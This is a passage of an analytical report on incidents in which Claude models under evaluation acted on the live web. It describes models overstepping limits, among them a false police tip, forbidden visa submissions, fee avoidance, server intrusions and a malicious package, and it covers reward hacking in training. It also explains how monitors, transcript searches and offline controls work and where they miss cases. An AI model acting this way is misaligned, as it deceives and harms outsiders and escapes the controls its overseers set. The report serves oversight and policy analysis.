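Claude models did encounter flawed environments in training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Claude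 Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, so these measures came too late for its original training.

In the September assessment, Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. Training transcripts contained examples of it. If the tasks had been rewarding biased reasoning, these examples would be expected to become more common as training went on, but they did not. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

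This doesn't contradict the August experiment, which concerned a willingness to do harm for a high score. A model can have that willingness without misreading any evidence. Flawed training tasks remain a plausible contributor to the October cases, where persistence matters more than misread evidence. Anthropic cautioned in August that cheating in training was not the only cause of such problems, but its decision to modify Claude's training after the October cases suggests that it considers training at least part of the cause here too.

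### What earlier tests had shown

Claude Haiku 4.5 had looked reassuring in earlier tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covered its safety when working autonomously and its tendency to find shortcuts in tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the model got a perfect score on the kind of evaluation in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail.

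Blackmail tests measure something different from the failure in Philadelphia. In a typical test, a model learns that someone plans to shut it down, and it has the means to threaten that person. The wrong choice is dramatic and easy to recognize. On the police website, Haiku 4.5 faced no threat and had nothing to gain from a false tip. A model can reliably refuse to blackmail people and still fail to notice that a real person may read what it submits through an ordinary web form.

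Haiku 4.5 also often recognized that it was in a test, which makes its good results weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere. But testers cannot assume that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test. The Philadelphia exercise really was a test, and a model that thinks it is only producing examples may take less care over what it sends.

Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so a model had to either give up or break the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those two models also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on Anthropic's separate test.

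Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. An agent on the live web can easily encounter a task with no permitted solution.

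## How the cases were found and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic found most of the cases in the October report by searching old transcripts. It began the search on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic soon found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police five days earlier.

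Rijo notes that the operator of da.gd contacted Anthropic directly, so the review may not have found every case. It is unclear whether Anthropic learned about the link shorteners from that message.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. To disclose its findings quickly, the company used an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses what to examine as it goes. The search found the three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, a week after the review began.

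The search also missed a set of transcripts. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic discovered more runs that had had internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. In July, relying on its quick search, the company had wrongly dated the earliest incidents to April.

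Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Others came from reinforcement learning environments and from subagents, which an agent launches to do part of its work.

The company first searched this collection for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else of similar or worse severity.

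The scan found the four incidents again, which shows that it could detect incidents of that kind, although Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it ran the scan. The first stage, which filters for public web addresses, works better on hacking tests that are supposed to be offline, where such an address is a warning sign. In a browsing test, every page the agent opens adds an address to the transcript, so the filter rules out few transcripts and the result depends on the second stage's criteria.

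### From break-ins to web forms

Anthropic first looked for break-ins. Rijo reports that by October 9 the company had found no others as severe as those it had reported in July and September. After that first pass, it looked for milder cases in which a model had used a real website in ways nobody intended.

The timing fits this account. Anthropic published the results of the 481-million-transcript scan on September 9 and discovered the Philadelphia tip on September 28. Either the tip's transcript was in that collection and the scan did not flag it because it was too minor, or it was outside the collection, which covered many of the non-hacking evaluations but not necessarily all. The first would be a matter of priorities, but the second would be more worrying, because even a scan that large would have left out tests in which Claude was acting on strangers' websites.

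Milder cases are also harder to search for. An agent that breaks into a server usually leaves distinctive traces, such as attack commands or stolen passwords. The false tip was an ordinary form submission, and only its content and recipient made it a problem. A reviewer who asks for every form Claude submitted will get a huge number of harmless search queries. Asking only for harmful forms means relying on the reviewing model to recognize the harm, and it may miss some of the same harms as the model that sent the form.

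Anthropic was still reviewing transcripts when it published its October report. It was scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its own internal use of Claude, and the reinforcement learning environments that have internet access. It said it planned to report new cases as it found them.

The training transcripts deserve particular attention because reinforcement learning can reinforce the behavior. Getting around a fee costs the website's owner money even in an evaluation, but if a model does so during training and earns a high score, it also becomes more likely to use similar workarounds.

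### The changes made by August

Before July, Anthropic relied largely on one safeguard in its cybersecurity evaluations, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but acknowledged in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had finished. Sampling works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If reviewers check 5 percent of runs, they have a 95 percent chance of missing a single run that goes wrong.

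Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own evaluations. During the pause, it moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and built a live monitor that checks the model's tool requests before they run. The monitor looks for signs that the model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. If it finds any, it blocks the request, ends the task and alerts a person.

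Anthropic built a similar monitor for reinforcement learning but had to modify it, because a model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it can learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the conduct. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or install an updated monitor.

Anthropic also extended its offline monitors, which read transcripts afterwards and flag suspect conduct, to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. It also worked on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, distinguishes offline monitoring from "blocking interventions", such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers.

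Anthropic gave similar rules to outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asked them to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test, under close human supervision, and to report any successful escape. It also asked them to run a monitor during the test that is given the in-scope targets and actions, so that it can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

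These were sensible responses to break-ins, but they were a poor fit for what Claude had done on the police and visa websites. The live monitor checked for unexpected internet access, but the Philadelphia test was meant to use the internet. Much of the August work concerned models before release, and Haiku 4.5 was already on the market. The pause covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so Anthropic could continue its form-filling exercise. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications went out in August, while the company was tightening its other tests.

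### Switching off the internet

By October 9, Anthropic had gone further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also describes the cut-off as covering every evaluation. This stopped the test behind the Philadelphia tip, at least in its original form, because Claude needs web access to perform tasks on random web pages.

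Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This condition is reasonable but loose. "Reliably" could mean nine times out of ten or 999 times out of 1,000, which is a large difference for a test that runs thousands of times. "Behaviors like these" could mean false tips and visa forms, or anything that misleads a stranger or uses a service without permission. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has met the condition.

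It is unclear whether Anthropic had restored web access for its tests by December. EconoTimes wrote on December 5 that Anthropic had switched off "some live web capabilities" and narrowed internet access for models under evaluation. Read literally, this describes a smaller restriction than the one in October, which might mean that some access had returned. But the article does not mention a restoration and may be loosely describing the original cut-off.

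The cut-off applies only to evaluations. The researcher's statistics project was internal work, so an agent that works around a fee for an employee would still have web access. Customers' agents also continue to use the web. In both cases, protection has to come from Claude's own conduct, the limits on its tools and the monitors.

### How well the monitors perform

In September, Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents it had studied in depth by then and found that its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three main incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions when the coding tool works on its own, would have blocked two. Anthropic's new offline monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the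 model's biased reasoning misled them, but they caught the others.

According to Rijo, Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the October cases, which is that its new tooling blocked every case it described. This is useful evidence, since a monitor that failed on the cases that prompted it would be hard to defend. It also suggests that the tooling goes beyond the August monitor's original purpose of catching attempts to break out of a sandbox, because using an ordinary tip form doesn't look like one.

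But a perfect record on a few known cases leaves a lot of uncertainty. A monitor that misses 63 percent of all cases of a certain kind would still catch three in a row about 5 percent of the time. The table applies the same calculation to larger numbers of cases.

| Cases tested, all of them blocked | Miss rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
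| 10 | 26 percent |
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the cases were a random sample of what the monitor will encounter later. Anthropic had already found these cases, and its engineers could have designed or adjusted the tooling with them in mind. A monitor built after the Philadelphia tip should recognize a false witness statement, but that is much weaker evidence that it would stop an agent from booking an unnecessary appointment or starting a made-up conversation with a company's support staff.

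Another weakness of replaying old cases is that the replay normally ends when the monitor blocks the harmful step, but a real agent might carry on. Anthropic attributes the October cases to Claude's tendency to look for another way when something stops it, and a blocked request could prompt the same behavior. The August monitor avoided this problem by ending the whole task. A monitor that only refuses one action would also have to catch each later attempt.

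Because the review is unfinished, Anthropic could test the monitor more fairly by freezing it now and running it on cases that reviewers find later. Nobody could have adjusted the monitor to fit those cases. The results would still cover only cases the review could find, but they would come closer to measuring how the monitor handles something new.

#### False alarms

A monitor should be judged on how often it blocks harmless actions as well as how often it catches harmful ones, since one that blocked every action would have blocked every case in the October report. Harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones on the live web. If each run of a browsing test involves 100 harmless actions, a monitor that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 will end almost 10 percent of the runs unnecessarily, assuming every block ends the task.

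Those interruptions would probably be concentrated in tasks that involve forms, payments and accounts, where testers most need to know how an agent behaves. The test would then understate what the model can do on those tasks and provide fewer examples of what it does wrong.

False alarms also tire the people who check them. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the same problem will arise with live monitors that alert a person if most alerts are false. A less sensitive monitor sends fewer alerts, but it is also more likely to miss a message to a police department.

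More false alarms are acceptable with offline monitors, since a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the agent. Offline monitors can't take back a form the agent has already sent, but they could have greatly shortened the delay in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. If an offline monitor had flagged the transcript overnight, the company could have written to the police the next day.

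### The cost of testing offline

Testers can run an agent without internet access, using mock websites or saved copies of real pages. This is clearly safer for outsiders, since an agent on a closed network can't submit forms on real websites.

Working on a saved copy of a website is also less like real use, because the copy only shows what the site contained on one day and usually can't process a search, charge a fee or refuse an expired token the way the original would.

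Anthropic learned about some of these faults because its tests were on the live web, so a long cut-off could leave it knowing less about its own products. If the Philadelphia test had used mock pages, Haiku 4.5 might have filled in an imitation tip form and the testers might have seen no problem. The first agent to send the police an invented sighting could then have been a customer's. That doesn't justify experimenting on a police department, which had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from it.

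Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. Website owners could agree to host tests, perhaps on a copy of their site that nobody else uses. Testers could also restrict an agent to a list of approved addresses, or let it read pages but not submit forms. Read-only access would have prevented the tip and the visa applications. It might not have prevented the unpaid database queries, because on many websites a query is just a request for a page.

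None of these options would be as varied as randomly chosen pages. But that variety was useful mainly for testing whether Claude could handle unfamiliar websites, and testers can learn a good deal about that from pages the agent only reads.

### Who can check

Almost everything known about the review and the monitors comes from Anthropic. An affected organization can search its own logs, as the Philadelphia police did, but it can't see the transcript or the millions of others that Anthropic scanned. Only someone with access to Anthropic's records can determine whether the review was thorough or how well the monitors work.

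METR is the outside body best placed to do this. By September 9, it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents independently. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. The agreement predates the October report and concerns those four break-ins, so it doesn't by itself commit METR to examining the web forms, the gated data or the link shorteners.

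METR's access soon became broader. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Abdullahi (2026) also covers the arrangement in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. It is unclear how independent this oversight can be, since METR relies on Anthropic's permission, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers.

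The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos 5, so it did not have to wait for Anthropic to search its files. It reported the model's unsanctioned actions on August 4, more than two months before Anthropic published its assessment of them. The October cases came from Anthropic's own tests and transcripts. An outside reviewer could publish how many transcripts Anthropic had searched, how many cases it had found, and how often the new monitors missed a case or raised a false alarm, without naming the affected organizations.

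## How governments responded

Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on Wednesday, October 7. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the company contacted the department on Thursday. On Friday, the day it published its report, Anthropic gave the details to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that was then five days old. Prokerala reports that Anthropic says it notified every agency involved. The dates for the other agencies, including the state agency whose fee Claude avoided, are not public.

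According to the Force, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the State Department apparently did not hear about the visa applications for at least eight days. Other companies had been slower. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that its agent had breached a Medicare portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

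### The White House statement

The Super Intelligence Force responded on October 9 in a statement to Axios. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation". They said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and set up safeguards to prevent a repeat.

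The Force also expected Anthropic in particular to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public" and to provide "remediation services" to the affected organizations and any Americans who had been harmed. The term "remediation services" fits a data breach, after which companies often pay for credit monitoring, better than it fits these cases. Anthropic could help the university by giving it the record of what Claude did on its server, but a police department that has deleted a spam message probably needs no further help.

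Anthropic did not name the organizations, some of which had asked not to be named. This is also hard to reconcile with full transparency to the public. The Force did not say whether it expected Anthropic to name them.

The Force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". This is much harsher than Anthropic's word, "unintended", and it also suggests intent, since fraud normally requires an intent to deceive. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic's staff wanted Claude to send the police a false tip. The Force may have meant only that the forms contained false information.

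Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce these demands or punish a company that ignored them. "Immediately" could mean right after an incident or right after the company discovers it, and in Philadelphia those dates were 72 days apart. The Force also did not define "incident", which could include any chatbot error that inconvenienced someone.

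### The Force and the accord behind it

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the Force would consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

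The statement about Anthropic was the Force's first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) and a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The Force held its first formal meeting afterward, on October 15, when it adopted its charter and started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

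In its statement, the Force pointed to "a memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with the leading AI companies. This is most likely the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had signed on September 29. (On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", hence the Force's name.)

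Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and after release.
- An internal team verifies that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
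- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Under a clause in the first layer that bears directly on the October cases, companies should ensure that their models do not hack technical systems or access them in unintended ways. Claude's commands on the university server plainly fall under this clause. The Philadelphia tip does so only at a stretch, if at all, because Claude lied in a public form but used the form as its designers intended. The tip and the visa applications also came before the accord, so they could not have broken it.

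The four layers do not include a duty to report incidents to the government. The accord therefore gives some support to the Force's demand that companies fix problems, but very little to its demand that they report them. Even the support for fixing problems is only moral, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the accord's terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

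Nothing else the administration did that month made the statement law. Participants in the October 15 meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Stan. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. An agency normally needs a statute, a regulation or a contract to impose a duty on a private company. The Force cited none of these, although Axios's headline called the statement a "mandate".

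A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement. Ferguson's commission can sue businesses over unfair or deceptive practices, and an AI company that wants federal contracts has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who signed it. But this pressure depends on who holds office and how much they care, and companies have no written requirements to consult.

### What counts as a control incident

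The administration began to supply the missing definition within a week. At the October 15 meeting, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents, jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency.

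*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the central term, a "super intelligence control incident". An agent causes one when it does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the rules or safeguards its operator set to limit the task or keep people in control. The incident counts even if no outsider is affected. If an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause, the event belongs in another category. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

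Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and this seems right. The testers gave the model a practice form and forbade it to submit, but it sent the real form.

The false tip is a harder case. Claude's instructions did not mention forms, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that the model did not undermine any rule or safeguard. The tip would not be a near-miss either, because the danger was that detectives would believe it, not that Anthropic would lose control of the model.

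Using link shorteners to get around the fetch tool fits the definition better, if it counts as "significant", because the limits were Anthropic's own. A company applying the definition literally might therefore report the shorteners, which affected outsiders least, and leave out the message to the police. The definition suits an agency that wants to know whether companies can control their agents, but a police department mostly wants to know whether somebody has lied to it. A better test for that would be whether the agent had deceived an outsider or used a system without the owner's permission.

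The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Anthropic's decision to keep its evaluations offline until its monitors are reliable fits the last of these requests. Anthropic has published much less about the root causes of the October cases than about those of the break-ins it analyzed in September.

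Only Congress could make such reporting compulsory nationwide, and it had not done so by the end of November. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress plausibly could. In Thallam's view, the recent failures at AI laboratories came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them. This fits the July and September incidents, but it fits Philadelphia less well because Claude was meant to be online there.

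### The state reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta say that all three laws define such incidents in essentially the same narrow way, and that no AI break-out so far has clearly met the definition.

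As California passed it in 2025, SB 53 counts four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
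- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

The false tip meets none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the fourth kind requires Claude to deceive Anthropic, but here it deceived the police. The twenty visa forms fall even further short, since nobody processed them. The university server comes closest because Claude was acting on a machine it had no right to use, but the law would still require an injury or a risk of catastrophe.

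When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That break-in was more serious than an unpaid database query, so the query would not be reportable either.

The laws may also not cover the models involved. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic has said the model behind the visa applications was not a frontier model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line of models.

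The laws focus on outcomes, which gives odd results in a case like Philadelphia, where Claude's tip was labeled as spam in police records. If the tip had reached a detective, who went to question someone near the street Claude named, and the encounter ended in an injury, California might have had a reportable incident. That would still require Haiku 4.5 to count as a frontier model and sending the tip to count as a loss of control. Claude's actions would have been the same in either case, but whether California heard about them would have depended on the spam label.

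| Source of the duty | Deadline | Position of the October cases |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force, but the cases do not appear to meet the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not in force until January 1, 2027, with essentially the same definition |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | Not in force until the beginning of 2027, with essentially the same definition |
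| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | In force, but its coverage of such cases is disputed |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | "Immediately" | Apparently covered, but with no stated penalty |

If the definitions had been broader, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour one. It discovered the tip on September 28, notified the police on October 7 and published its report on October 9. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on October 13, and the 72-hour deadline on October 1, six days before the notice to the police. Neither deadline would have shortened the ten weeks the tip went unnoticed, because both would have started only when Anthropic found it.

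Reports under these laws also go to the state. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, so police in Philadelphia could have used one only after that office passed it on. Requiring notice to the recipient of a false message would help that organization more than requiring notice to a regulator, but SB 53's reporting rule does not require notice to recipients.

States that want a lower threshold could rewrite the definition. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will matter in the rest of the United States and abroad. The New York and Illinois definitions closely resemble California's, which suggests that its choices already matter elsewhere. However, if the threshold is so low that every form an agent wrongly submits becomes reportable, state offices will receive many trivial reports and may overlook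 the serious ones.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule, but it leaves unclear which incidents companies must report. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack, and the office judged its disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report the hack, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Of the October cases, the university server is the most likely to qualify under that guidance. The tip and the visa forms involved no breach of anyone's security.

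### Who is liable

Reporting laws specify who must be told about an incident. They do not establish whether Anthropic owes the university anything or has committed an offense, and lawyers have published little about the October cases specifically.

The federal statute that most obviously applies to the server is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or went beyond the access they had. Fischer and Presta conclude that when AI systems act by themselves, "no clear responsible party can be identified", and that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack.

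It is easy to identify who was running Claude, but prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at Anthropic intended it to enter the university's server. The statute was written for human intruders, whose intentions a court can infer from what they typed. But Claude chose the commands, and the people who started the run may have learned about them only when Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. A court would have to decide whether a model's apparent purpose counts as the company's intent, a question with no settled answer.

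A civil claim for negligence does not require intent. The university would have to show that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. Its case would be stronger if Claude entered the server after July, because Anthropic knew by then that its models had attacked real systems during tests, but the date is not public. The loss might be a few days of staff time spent checking logs and files, which may not be worth a lawsuit.

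Laws against false statements raise the same difficulty about state of mind. It is a federal crime to make a materially false statement to the government "knowingly and willfully". Pennsylvania law also makes it an offense for people to pretend to give police information about a crime when they know they have none. A person who had written Claude's message would closely fit that description, but Claude is not a person and the state cannot charge it. A company is usually considered to know what its employees know, and no employee is known to have been aware of the tip before September 28.

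The Force used the word "fraudulent" in its statement and told companies to cooperate with law enforcement, but it did not announce a criminal investigation. In its comments to Axios, the State Department mainly offered reassurance that its systems were safe. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable and asked for preventive measures.

The argument about intent gets weaker with each incident a company discloses. A first false tip can pass for an unforeseen accident. But if Anthropic restored web access and another model sent another police department an invented sighting, a plaintiff could quote the October report as proof that the company knew the risk. Hoefer makes the general point that a candid incident report, by recording what failed and what engineers knew at the time, helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps someone trying to prevent the next failure. Companies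 therefore have a reason to write vaguely or avoid investigating closely.

The administration seems to have taken this worry seriously. In mid-November, the Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months when companies report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This account may be unreliable, because Emergent is a software company and its article relies on an unnamed official and wrongly dates the Force's creation to late September. If the account is accurate, the administration offered companies protection about five weeks after warning them about delayed notification.

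Such protection would not stop a university from suing or a state prosecutor from bringing charges, because a federal agency can only promise not to act itself. The offer also reportedly concerned "critical" incidents, and it is unclear whether an invented police tip would qualify. If it does not, a company that discloses a serious break-in could get more protection than one that discloses a false tip.

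## How serious the cases were

Anthropic makes two claims about severity in its October report. One is that the cases it had identified by then had "minimal real-world impact". The other is that the behavior was "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the incidents it had reported on July 30 and September 9. (Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers and users want.)

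An action can be serious because of the damage it did, the damage it could easily have done, or what it suggests about how the model will act next time. The most serious case by one of these measures may not be the most serious by another. Of the incidents in its July report, Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company had the worst impact, but it later became most concerned about Claude Mythos 5's conduct in a different incident.

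### The incidents of July and September

All four earlier incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic had wrongly told the models they had no internet access, and its instructions did not limit where they could look for the flag.

Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

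Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and thought it needed a phone number to get the address. To pay for a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to enter the company's database.

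An internal research model could not reach its practice target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application using well-known methods and entered accounts unrelated to the exercise. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

The fourth incident was the January break-ins by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has studied it less closely than the other three, but tentatively considers it no worse. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four.

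These incidents changed Anthropic's assessment of its models as a whole. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### The British tests and OpenAI's cases

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's general releases include. The model had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations.

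In October, Anthropic compared the severity of the cases only with that of the incidents it had reported in July and September. Its assessment of the British tests came two weeks later. Those tests resemble the October cases more closely than the earlier incidents do in one respect, because the testers meant the model to be online. A connection left open by mistake therefore can't explain its conduct.

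OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), the models were trying to get the solutions to the cybersecurity benchmark they were being tested on. Willison called Anthropic's July incidents similar but "less impressive". ABC News reports that the Hugging Face breach led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

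Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions that in September OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior.

OpenAI's agents also broke into several websites, some run by the Australian government, according to Bot Mutiny. Fischer and Presta reported that one agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Google's Gemini model guessed login details for three real companies' websites during a test in May. Google says it stopped each time, according to Bot Mutiny.

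### The harm done

The known harm from the October cases was minor. Neither the police nor the State Department acted on the forms, and the state agency lost a fee. The university may have lost the most, if its staff had to check the server for changes. These cases were far less serious than running malicious code on 15 systems or deleting a company's records.

But Anthropic's claim covers only the cases it had found by October 9, and the affected organizations may not know enough to correct it. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organizations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An organization's silence is therefore weak evidence that it suffered no harm.

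Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, none of the October cases involved customer data. That does not rule out other private data, which could include a university's research files or a state agency's records.

### The harm risked

The possible harm was also fairly small in most of the October cases. A detective could have wasted time on the false tip, or suspected the wrong person because of it. The visa applications could have taken up officials' time. The link shorteners put very little at risk.

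The gated-data cases are harder to assess. Bot Mutiny reports that one local government's online property map kept valid access tokens in a settings file. Mythos 5 opened the file, took the tokens and queried the map's server directly. The possible harm depends on what else the tokens gave access to. There was little to expose if the server held only what the map already displayed, but the same request could have been a serious breach of privacy if the server also held owners' private details.

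The university server is the hardest case for Anthropic's comparison. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and could not reach a tool the university hosted. It obtained the code of a program on the server, found an injection flaw in it and used the flaw to run commands. The internal research model had also used an injection flaw when it broke into a company, so the two intrusions were technically similar.

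The university case was probably milder because Claude was looking for a working analysis tool, which gave it less reason to collect passwords than searching for a hidden flag would have. That made deliberate damage less likely but did little to prevent an accident. If one of Claude's commands had deleted a research group's data, the case would look much more like the earlier incidents, even though Claude's access and purpose would have been the same.

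### What the conduct suggests

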